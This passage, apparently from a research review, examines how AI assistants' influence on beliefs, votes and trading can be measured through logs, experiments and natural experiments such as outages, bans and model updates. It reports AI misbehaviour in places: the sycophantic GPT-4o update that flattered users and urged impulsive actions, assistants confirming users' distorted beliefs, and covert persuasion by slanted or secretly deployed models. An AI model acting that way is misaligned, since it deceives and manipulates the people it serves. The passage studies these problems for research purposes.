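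*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* examined 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, none of which is a random sample of AI users. Politics came up in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, whose users had agreed to the release of their chats, and in 3.9% of those in LMSYS-Chat, which came from a site for comparing models. The figure was 18.7% in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public through links, perhaps because people like to share political exchanges.

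In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with one user message were political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Counting conversations therefore probably understates the share of time people spend on political ones.

Two AI models classified the users' messages but not the assistants' replies, so the results can't show whether an assistant argued for anything. The main model found 92% of the messages that human coders considered political. It also labelled about a fifth of the non-political messages in the test set as political, so the true shares of political messages may be lower.

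The paper also measured how conversations changed when the Associated Press declared on 6 November 2024 that Donald Trump had won the presidential election. It used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares the periods just before and just after an event and assumes that, without the event, there would have been no sudden change. After the announcement, Americans' political messages became more likely to express an opinion, more emotional and more ideologically extreme. Conversations in other countries showed no comparable change. Americans did not raise politics much more often than before, and the size of any increase depended on how the paper defined politics.

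This estimates the effect of an event on conversations, not the effect of an assistant on beliefs. Messages may have been more extreme because the result had hardened people's views, or because different people had more to say that day. The announcement would also be a poor instrument for measuring the assistant's influence. The first stage would be weak because political use hardly changed, and the exclusion restriction would fail because people also heard the result on television and discussed it with friends.

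Free Systems used a similar natural experiment. Eight states in its data held primary elections in May, and 22 others held theirs later. The primaries raised the political share of conversations in the May states by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, relative to the later states. Only two of 210 topics rose more, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But a primary also brings advertisements and canvassers, so any change in voters' opinions that month could have come from them instead of Claude.

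### Signs of influence in a transcript

Researchers can search the text for signs that an assistant has affected someone, instead of counting topics. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values. (This Sharma, then at Anthropic, is not the one who studied Amazon's links.)

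One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, as when an assistant tells them they are right about a government plot, in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

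Software development made up around 40% of all use in Claude's records, so changes in how much programmers use Claude affect every other subject's percentage. If programmers doubled their use and nobody else changed theirs, the share of every other subject, including politics, would fall by more than a quarter.

The researchers rated the "potential" for harm because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, which seldom show a person's values or what they did next. They also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found signs of a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Sharma, McCain and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

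That is reasonable for counting people who acted on a false belief after such a conversation, but the assistant may have caused fewer false beliefs than that. In the most common pattern, users sought confirmation and built on it, so many probably held the belief already. Someone who thinks their colleagues are spying on them and confronts them after Claude agrees might have confronted them anyway.

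The classifier's accuracy is also hard to judge. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all except the severe ones.

### Why agreement is not influence

Suppose that 100 users ask an assistant about a local ballot measure, read its case for voting yes and reply that it has convinced them. Fifty already intended to vote yes. Another 20 are being polite and will vote no. The remaining 30 switch from no to yes, but 18 of them would have switched anyway after reading the official voter guide. The assistant has therefore changed 12 votes, although the log contains 100 apparent successes.

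Ten other users end the conversation without comment, think about it for a few days and switch to yes because of what they read. The log does not record that switch. An analyst with only the transcripts could not tell these groups apart, because the vote takes place elsewhere and the log does not show what the same people would have done without the assistant.

Usage records often don't include an initial opinion to compare with a later one. Only 8.2% of the political conversations in WildChat included an explicit statement of the user's position. User ratings also can't replace a measure of the outcome. In Claude's feedback data, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

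### Reach multiplied by effect

Records of use become more informative when researchers combine them with experiments. Chen and colleagues did this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using a model from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book on public opinion. In this receive-and-accept model, a message can change someone's mind only if the person first receives it and then accepts it. Applied to an assistant, the model gives

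average effect on all users = share reached × average effect on those reached

Logs can show how many people discuss a topic with an assistant, and experiments can estimate how much those conversations change what people decide. In an invented example, a million users vote on a ballot measure, and 6% of them, or 60,000 people, discuss it with an assistant that favours a yes vote. If these conversations raise the yes vote among those 60,000 by 2 percentage points, they add 1,200 votes, or 0.12 points across all users. A 21-point rise would add 12,600 votes, or 1.26 points, and the same log would fit either result. The UBI trial implies an effect of about 2 points for people who encountered its covert arguments, and it found an effect of 21 points for an overt conversation.

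The second factor must be the average effect on the people reached, who may differ from the participants in an experiment. Suppose 40,000 of the 60,000 follow politics closely and move by 1 point, while the other 20,000 are undecided and move by 10 points. The assistant then adds 400 + 2,000 = 2,400 votes. An experiment with equal numbers of both groups would give an average effect of 5.5 points, which would lead to a prediction of 3,300 votes.

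Chen and colleagues measured reach by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even with a $1 reward, only 73 (0.9%) of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. The researchers assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, which would yield around 57,000 votes.

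Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This comparison depends on treating the two unequally. They assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in the real world as in their survey experiment, but that a video advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest answer from the 12 experts they consulted. The median answer, 14%, would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect and that their assumption about advertising was conservative.

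### The dispute over missing evidence

Simon thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention, and so doubts that AI's success in experiments will carry over to everyday life. Tadepalli's best evidence that it has not carried over is a campaign in the 2026 midterms that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved 21 points, as people did in the UBI trial's overt conversations, support among the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points.

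Tadepalli also argues that persuasion by AI should have been visible in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, lost heavily. They also did worse than the polls predicted, by about four points in key races. But watching an advertisement made with AI is very different from talking with an AI, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Amazon's comparison of Rufus users with non-users also lacks a counterfactual.

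Small effects would be hard to detect even in an ideal study. By a standard calculation, a trial that randomly gave people the slanted assistant or a neutral one would need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.26 points in a yes-or-no vote. It would need about 2.7 million in each group for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 points. The absence of visible effects is therefore reasonable evidence against shifts of many points across the electorate, but weak evidence against smaller shifts that could still decide a close vote.

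Foreign influence operations have also had little success. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on operations using ChatGPT described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. However, the report covers only operations that OpenAI detected.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. But Linch stresses that this ability is hard to measure and thinks experiments may underestimate it. In an OpenAI test, contractors' ratings placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly used the same model on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge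 their opinions, its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile for changing minds. The two tests measured different things, so the gap is not clear evidence that laboratory tests understate persuasiveness.

The Reddit case suggests that AI can persuade people outside a survey when it already has their attention. Campaign chatbots have to win that attention, so the low response to them is weak evidence of what a company could achieve by slanting an assistant that users already bring their questions to. The UBI trial is more relevant, and its covert arguments had little effect even on the people they reached.

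## Natural experiments on news media and AI assistants

Multiplying reach by effect requires guessing how well an experiment's result applies to ordinary users. Natural experiments, in which people gain or lose access to a source of information, avoid this guess by measuring reach and effect together. Economists studied television news this way long before ChatGPT existed, and they could use official election results to measure the outcome.

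### The arrival of Fox News

Fox News, a conservative 24-hour cable channel, launched in October 1996. Cable companies had limited room for new channels and signed with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns got the channel in different years. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, carried Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed late.

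DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used the availability of Fox News on local cable as their instrument. They compared voting in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by 2000. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News than in the others. They estimated that Republicans gained about 200,000 votes nationwide as a result, in a very close election.

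The first stage comes from a separate survey of television audiences in 568 towns. Having Fox News on local cable raised the share of residents who watched it for at least half an hour a week by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the adjustments.

Towns with Fox News were on average more than twice as large as towns without it, so the comparison depends on adjusting for such differences. Placebo tests support the adjustment. Towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than other towns between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed. Having Fox News on cable also did not raise CNN's audience, which might have risen if Fox News had gone to towns with growing interest in news.

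### Channel numbers

By 2002, the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox News, so availability no longer varied enough to serve as an instrument. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox News's channel number instead. The most popular channels tend to have low numbers, and people looking for something to watch usually start there, so they are more likely to come across Fox News on channel 25 than on channel 65. Cable systems often gave new channels the next free number, which depended on when each system had upgraded its equipment and finished its negotiations.

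Moving Fox News down by one standard deviation, or roughly 15 numbers, raised average viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week. This is a small change, but Martin and Yurukoglu measured it precisely enough for the instrument to be a strong one. It raised the Republican vote in 2008 by about 0.3 points. The Wald ratio is

0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12 points per weekly minute

or about 7 points for an extra hour a week. The hourly figure is an extrapolation, because the instrument changed viewing by only a few minutes. It is also a local average treatment effect (LATE) for people whose viewing depended on the channel's number. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that these people had weaker political attachments than most and were easier to persuade.

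The instrument would be invalid if cable companies had given Fox News lower channel numbers in conservative areas. Satellite subscribers provide a good test because they live in the same places but see a national channel list. If local taste had determined the cable channel number, satellite subscribers would also have watched more Fox News where that number was low, but they did not.

Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable had it. With better data, the estimated effect on the 2000 vote was 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points, a little over half the original estimate. Random errors usually make an estimate too small, so these errors may not have been random.

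### The persuasion rate

An effect of less than one point on the vote looks tiny, but few people started watching Fox News because of cable, and some of them already voted Republican. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of exposed people, among those not already convinced, whom the message led to act. The usual formula is

f = (y₁ − y₀) / (e₁ − e₀) × 1 / (1 − c)

where y₁ and y₀ are the shares of people who take the action with and without the instrument, e₁ and e₀ are the shares exposed, and c is the share who would have acted anyway. The first part is the Wald ratio. In the invented shop, the ratio was 7.5 points and 20% of uninvited shoppers bought something, so the persuasion rate is 0.075/0.80, or 9.4%.

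For Fox News, DellaVigna and Kaplan added a correction for people who do not vote. The table shows their results, which depend on how a viewer is defined. The broad definition includes anyone who recalled watching in the past week, while the strict one includes only people whose diary showed at least half an hour of viewing.

| Towns compared within the same | Rise in Republican vote | Persuasion rate, broad definition | Persuasion rate, strict definition |
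|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | 0.42 points | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| County | 0.69 points | 8.3% | 28.3% |

The strict definition gives higher rates because it attributes the whole change in votes to fewer people. If the channel also persuaded people who watched for only ten minutes, those rates are too high. The broad rates could also be wrong, because most of the audience survey lacked the broad measure and DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated it by multiplying the strict one by 3.4, the ratio between the two measures for CNN.

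Studies of AI assistants could report persuasion rates too. In the experiment with sponsored books, active promotion raised the share who chose one from 20% to 61%, a persuasion rate of 0.41/0.80, or about 51%. Choosing a free book is a much smaller commitment than changing a vote, so comparing this rate with the one for Fox News gives little evidence about which is more persuasive.

### Whose persuasion rate it is

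Jun and Lee (2018) showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual formula does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any real group of people. The Wald ratio describes only people whose exposure the instrument changed, but researchers usually estimate c from everyone in the comparison group. In the shop, the people who asked the assistant because of the invitation may have been keener to buy than average. If 40% of them would have bought anyway, their persuasion rate is 0.075/0.60, or 12.5%, rather than the 9.4% that the usual formula gives.

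The mismatch can produce impossible results. In an earlier field experiment, researchers gave some people free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* before an election for governor. In Jun and Lee's reanalysis of data on 701 participants, the subscription raised the share who regularly read a newspaper by about 6 percentage points and the share who voted for the Democrat by 5. The usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 110% from these data.

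Because the data linked each person's reading to their vote, Jun and Lee could calculate the rate for people who read regularly only because of the subscription. They estimated it at 81%, with an 80% confidence interval of 12% to 100%. For the whole group, they could say only that the rate was between 7% and 63%.

The lower limit of 7% requires no data on who read the paper. It is the intent-to-treat effect divided by the share of the comparison group who did not take the action, and it assumes that the message discouraged nobody from taking the action. The same method gives a minimum of about 0.4% to 0.7% for Fox News across the whole population. This minimum is low because it allows for the possibility that the channel had no effect on anyone whose viewing did not depend on whether local cable carried it, so the true rate may be higher.

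Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, extended the idea to changes that reach different places at different times, such as a new school curriculum introduced province by province in China. They distinguish a forward rate from a backward rate. In the first invented example, 300 of 1,000 shoppers bought something after asking the assistant, and 225 would have bought without it:

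- The forward rate is 75/775, or 9.7%. It is the share of people who would not have bought anything whom the assistant led to buy.
- The backward rate is 75/300, or 25%, the same as the causal share.

An assistant can therefore change few minds but still account for a large share of a company's sales, if sales would otherwise be rare. Like the causal share, both rates are minimums if the assistant talks anyone out of buying.

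### ChatGPT outages and share trading

During an outage, everyone loses access to an assistant at once, usually without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with more short-term institutional investors.

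The researchers used eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, according to Chong's article for Singapore Management University, *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading did not fall until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, but Alvin Lee's article from the same university, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%.

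*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied small investors separately, using 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 that lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. It compared trading in 2,340 companies' shares during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The result held when the paper excluded days with company news or major economic announcements. When it repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier, it found no statistically significant effect.

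The weakest assumption is that outages affected trading only by removing access to ChatGPT. Chong could identify the causes of 11 outages, which included power failures at a cloud provider's data centre. Such a failure might also disrupt other services that investors use. He reports that Cheng and colleagues searched the news for other services that failed at the same time, which reduces this concern for their eight outages.

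Neither study has a measured first stage, because the trading data do not show who was using ChatGPT. The estimates are therefore ITT effects on the whole market, and nobody can convert them into an effect per user. If some investors switched to another assistant, the effect of losing AI altogether would be larger than these estimates. Some investors may also have postponed trades until after an outage, and He's comparison counts those as trades that ChatGPT caused.

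### Whether ChatGPT makes investors trade alike

If millions of people ask the same model about the same shares, they may receive similar answers and make similar trades. He calls ChatGPT a "belief homogenizer", partly because share prices moved together less during its outages. The strongest common pattern in price movements across the market then explained 11.4% of the variation, compared with 17.0% at the same times on other days. The balance between small investors' buying and selling also became more volatile, as one would expect if they were no longer following a common signal.

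The evidence that prices moved more independently is stronger than the evidence about beliefs. He did not ask investors what they thought and had no access to their conversations or accounts. One set of measures uses unusually heavy trading in a company's shares as a sign of disagreement, but trading can be heavy for other reasons. Prices also reflect everyone's trades, so professionals losing access to ChatGPT could have caused some of the change that He attributes to small investors. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found larger falls in trading where short-term institutions owned more of the shares.

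He also describes a study by Even-Tov and colleagues of investors during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Losing access made the investments within each investor's portfolio more correlated and the portfolio more volatile. This need not contradict He's result, because ChatGPT might help each person diversify while also leading different people to buy and sell at the same time.

### Italy's ban

Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, while people in neighbouring countries could still use it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with developers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

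The comparison assumes that output in Italy would otherwise have followed the same course as in the other countries. Over only two days, a single local event could break that assumption. A fall of 50% is also surprisingly large for a tool that was about four months old. Even if half of the developers had relied on ChatGPT, all of them would have had to stop producing code for output to fall that much. Some may have spent those days looking for a way around the ban instead of working.

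Many Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in the use of Tor, software that can hide a user's location. The ban therefore probably reduced access less as the days passed, so the recovery in output does not show that developers could do without ChatGPT.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, measured exposure more directly. They ran AI-text detection software on financial analysts' work and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Comparing analysts of the same company removes the effect of that company's news, but not the effect of anything else that kept Italian analysts busy that month. Text detectors also make mistakes, and they cannot detect when an analyst consulted ChatGPT without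 copying its words.

### Browsing habits from before ChatGPT

Outages and bans show what happens when people lose an assistant for a few hours or weeks. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studies longer use, with browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Its instrument is the share of a household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, that was on websites that did things ChatGPT could later do. A household that spent hours looking up facts or getting help with homework had more use for a chatbot than one that mostly watched videos.

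Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT made time spent on leisure browsing roughly four and a half times as long (an increase of about 150 log points). Time on productive tasks, including time using ChatGPT, did not change. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT made those tasks more efficient and freed time for leisure.

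The exclusion restriction is hard to believe. It requires that browsing habits in 2021 affected later changes in leisure browsing only through ChatGPT. But a household that used many educational sites in 2021 may have had a child studying at home during the pandemic, who later went back to school or graduated. The researchers compared households of similar age, income and region and adjusted for broad types of browsing, but this may not capture such changes.

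Because the first stage is only 0.025, the calculation multiplies any remaining error by 40. The estimate of 150 log points comes from a difference of only about 4% in leisure browsing between households one standard deviation apart. If something other than ChatGPT caused half of that difference, the true effect would be about 75 log points. The records also exclude phones. If people moved their errands to a phone but kept watching films on the computer, leisure would make up a larger share of their recorded browsing even if their overall use of time had not changed.

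Blank and colleagues found that the websites that lost browsing time to ChatGPT were concentrated in categories such as search and news. An assistant may therefore influence its users' beliefs partly by replacing other sources. Those sources can include friends, whom people asked instead when they gave up ChatGPT for two weeks.

### An AI writing tool on Change.org

The petition website Change.org gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafted petitions from a short description. Australians got it eleven weeks later, in December 2023. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries.

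Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. Petitions also used more complicated language and became 23% more similar to one another on average. Independent raters thought petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But the estimated change in the share that received a comment within 30 days was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.3, and petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures.

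These are effects of having access to the tool, because the researchers could not be sure who had used it. They built a detector for the tool's style and estimated that the tool had written more than half of the petitions by people with access. If so, dividing by that share (the first stage) to estimate the effect of use would at most double the effects. Even at the top of the interval, using the tool would then have raised the chance of a comment by less than 3 points. Better writing may matter little if a petition's success depends mainly on how many people the author sends it to.

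The weakest assumption is that petitions in Australia would otherwise have changed in the same way as those in the other countries. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, during the eleven weeks, which could have affected what people wrote and how readers responded. But trends in the countries were similar before the launch, and adding New Zealand and India to the comparison gave consistent results. The referendum also seems unlikely to explain such a large, sudden change in length and vocabulary, though it could more easily have hidden a small change in comments or signatures.

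### Random access at Alibaba

Companies can create an instrument deliberately. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly chose which of its human customer service agents could use an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used random access as an instrument for actual use. Because Alibaba recorded use, the researchers could measure the first stage and estimate both the ITT of access and the LATE of use.

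The assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. Among the fifth of agents with the highest previous ratings, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. These agents spent more time away from the conversation and replied more slowly when they used the assistant.

Random assignment makes the estimates of the effect of access the most reliable in this group of studies. The estimates of the effect of use also depend on the exclusion restriction, which could fail if agents learned from suggestions they did not send. For example, an agent might read a suggested diagnosis and then write a reply in their own words. If the records do not count this as use, the LATE includes its benefit in the effect of the suggestions that agents did send, and is too high.

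In this experiment, workers used the tool, and their customers did not choose to consult it. The results are still a warning for studies of assistants in general, because customers rated the service higher even though, judging by repeat contacts, their problems were no more likely to stay solved.

### Having an assistant and the way it leans

These studies provide good evidence that AI assistants change how people trade and write, and weaker evidence that they change how people spend their time. None of them asked users about their political views or recorded how they voted. The trading data include share purchases, but researchers cannot use them to link a particular purchase to a conversation.

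Nearly all of them also estimate the effect of having an assistant, which differs from the effect of the assistant's lean. Suppose that 50% of voters would support a ballot measure without an assistant. With a balanced assistant that points out the measure's cost, support would be 47%. With an assistant that favours the measure, it would be 50%. An outage of the second assistant would leave support unchanged, so a researcher might conclude that the assistant had no influence, even though its lean raised support by 3 points compared with the balanced assistant.

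Trading data show a similar difference between activity and direction. Small investors traded less during outages, but the size of the imbalance between their buying and selling did not detectably change (He). *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined direction more closely and found that the tone of AI answers about shares was correlated with unusual returns on the same day. But good news about a company could both make the answers more positive and raise the share price, so the correlation does not show that the answers influenced investors.

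Research on news media has the same difficulty. When Fox News arrived in a town, the town got more news as well as a conservative channel. Martin and Yurukoglu could partly separate the two effects because they also studied the channel number of MSNBC, a network that was much closer to the political centre in 2008. Watching more MSNBC had no clear effect on votes, which suggests that extra cable news does not by itself help Republicans, though the estimate is imprecise. In the newspaper experiment, some people received the right-wing *Washington Times* instead of the *Washington Post*. According to DellaVigna and Kaplan, support for the Democrat rose in that group too, though not significantly, so the effect of receiving a newspaper may not match its political lean.

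A news channel's political lean can also change over time. Using a model of viewing and voting, Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. They attribute the growth to a larger audience and more conservative coverage. The 2008 figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. An assistant's influence could change in the same way, and companies update assistants far more often than a channel changes its politics.

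The trial on universal basic income gave every participant an assistant and randomly varied only its hidden instruction, which isolated the effect of the direction in which the assistant leaned. An equivalent natural experiment would need an event that changed an assistant's answers for some users while everyone kept access.

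## Designing a natural experiment on an assistant's influence

AI companies often change their assistants' answers, and some users get the change before others. To use such a change as an instrument, a researcher must know whether it alters what users read, whether the users who get it are chosen at random, and whether it could affect opinions or purchases other than through the assistant's answers. The researcher also needs a record of those opinions or purchases. The table compares eight kinds of event on these points.

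| Event | What changes for users | Who gets the change | Other routes to the outcome | Where outcomes could come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | No assistant for a few hours | Everyone at once | Other services may fail too | Sales or trades with exact times |
| Rollout by region or plan | A new version | Places and subscribers that differ from the rest | Local news and prices | Surveys, regional sales |
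| Rollout by random account | A new version | A random group | Users may notice and react | Surveys linked to accounts |
| Update or rollback for everyone | Different answers | Everyone within days | News coverage, other new features | Surveys already under way |
| Sudden change of instructions | Strange answers for a few hours | Whoever happens to ask | News coverage, replies that others see | Later public posts |
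| Routing between models | A different model | A random group, if the router ignores the question | Few, if users can't see the model | Surveys linked to accounts |
| Usage limit | A weaker model | Heavy users | Users may stop or wait | Company logs |
| Chance in a sampled reply | One different reply | Random, given the model's input | Other features of the reply | Later messages, surveys |

### Outages and usage limits

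The studies of ChatGPT outages used trading data, which record when each trade took place, but there is no such record of when people change their opinions. A short outage also prevents few of the conversations that might change them. If someone discusses politics with an assistant once a month, at a random hour, a two-hour outage has about a 1 in 360 chance of interrupting them, and they can ask again later. A large outage may leave no unaffected users to compare with those who lost access. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes an outage on 19 July 2026 that affected users in the United States, Europe, Ukraine, India and Japan.

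According to a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, a smaller model took over once users reached their usage limit. This changed the quality of the answers without cutting them off, so a researcher could compare decisions people made just before and just after reaching the limit. But only heavy users reach a limit, and someone who sees it coming may ask their most important question first.

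This instrument is no longer available for ordinary text chats with ChatGPT. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the limit for its Free and Go plans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* describes everyday text chats as unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse. The removal is also hard to use as an instrument, because a week earlier OpenAI had begun moving the same users to a new default model. In OpenAI's internal test, that model gave 62% fewer answers with factual errors on financial, medical and legal questions. If users made better decisions that autumn, either change could be the cause.

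### Rollouts by plan, region or account

Companies rarely release a feature to everyone at once. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* announced new voices that could vary by region and account, and an update for eligible Pro subscribers. When a feature is released by plan, researchers who compare users with and without it are comparing people who pay for an assistant with people who don't, and the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

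Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, show how much a study loses without a rollout to rely on. They followed 5,346 programmers on GitHub who started using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. In the month they started, the number of programming languages they used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if everyone had started a year earlier, so long-standing trends do not explain the rise.

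That placebo test cannot rule out that some programmers install Claude Code because they have already decided to build something in an unfamiliar language. The decision would then cause both the installation and the use of the new language. Activity also rose in the month before people started using it, which fits this explanation. Quispe and Xu therefore call their results associations, and suggest that regional rollouts of a free plan, price changes or eligibility cutoffs could provide the missing instrument.

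Regions are a much less efficient instrument than accounts, because people in the same region share news, prices and weather. Suppose that a survey questions 10,000 people in each region, and that regional events account for just 0.1% of the variation in how opinions change. The study would then need

1 + (10,000 − 1) × 0.001 ≈ 11

times as many people as one that randomised individual accounts. Interviewing more people in each region would hardly help, since the number of regions would stay the same.

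### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

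A researcher could compare people who happened to be surveyed while OpenAI's update was live with people surveyed earlier or later. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update prominently, and at first few users could have reacted to news about it. But users were exposed for only about four days, and the update also included changes to memory and fresher data.

The researcher would measure how far each person moved in the direction they already leaned, rather than the change in average opinion. A sycophantic assistant tells both supporters and opponents of a policy that they are right, so it could push the two sides apart and leave the average unchanged. The researcher would therefore need each person's opinion from before 24 April.

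The rollback also reached some users before others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back on the morning of 29 April, and paying users got it later that day. If OpenAI had started with randomly chosen accounts instead, the rollback would have created a fair comparison and need not have taken longer. Even then, a difference of a few hours could only reveal effects on decisions that people make immediately.

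The best opportunity came before the release, when OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which normally assigns users to two versions at random. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and these seemed to show that people liked the new version. If OpenAI had also given both groups a short survey, the test could have shown whether the update made people surer of their opinions or quicker to act on them.

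### Users who notice an update

Users who dislike an update may avoid it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, quotes a user who called GPT-5 a disaster but had found a way back to older models in the settings. Researchers should keep these users in the group the company assigned them to, because dropping them would bring back confounding.

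Public complaints can help researchers find the updates that users noticed, but they are a poor measure of influence. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, a chatbot app, to the version of the app available at the time. The average rating typically moved by about 0.3 stars out of 5 from one version to the next. The study did not follow individual users, and people who write reviews may be unusually annoyed with the app or unusually attached to it.

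Updates can also come too close together for a study to separate their effects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone on 10 February 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT three days later. A survey later that month would have picked up the effects of both changes.

### Unannounced changes at Mistral and Anthropic

Outsiders can detect a change in an assistant's answers by asking it the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) did this with five chatbot configurations from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Twice a day, each configuration judged the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents and 15 imaginary reforms.

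On 27 September the French company Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. The chatbot's judgements of the presidents' actions immediately became milder. The average strength of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, where 5 is the strongest, and its average confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Its comments became about three times as long.

Mistral had been moving accounts in phases since 14 September, so for a time some users had the old system and others the new one. If Mistral chose the order at random, the timing of each move would be an excellent instrument. Vasilyev could not check this, and Mistral would have to disclose when each account moved. The change would also be better suited to studying certainty than political direction, because the new system gave milder scores rather than ones that favoured one side. The longer comments or the new interface could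 also cause any effect.

On five days between 15 and 21 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores and expressed more doubt, with no visible sign that it had changed. It returned to normal when Anthropic released its successor. Vasilyev doesn't know why. An unnoticed change makes the exclusion restriction more plausible because users can't react to news of it. But daily questions from a test account don't show how many other users got the same answers.

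### Grok and South Africa

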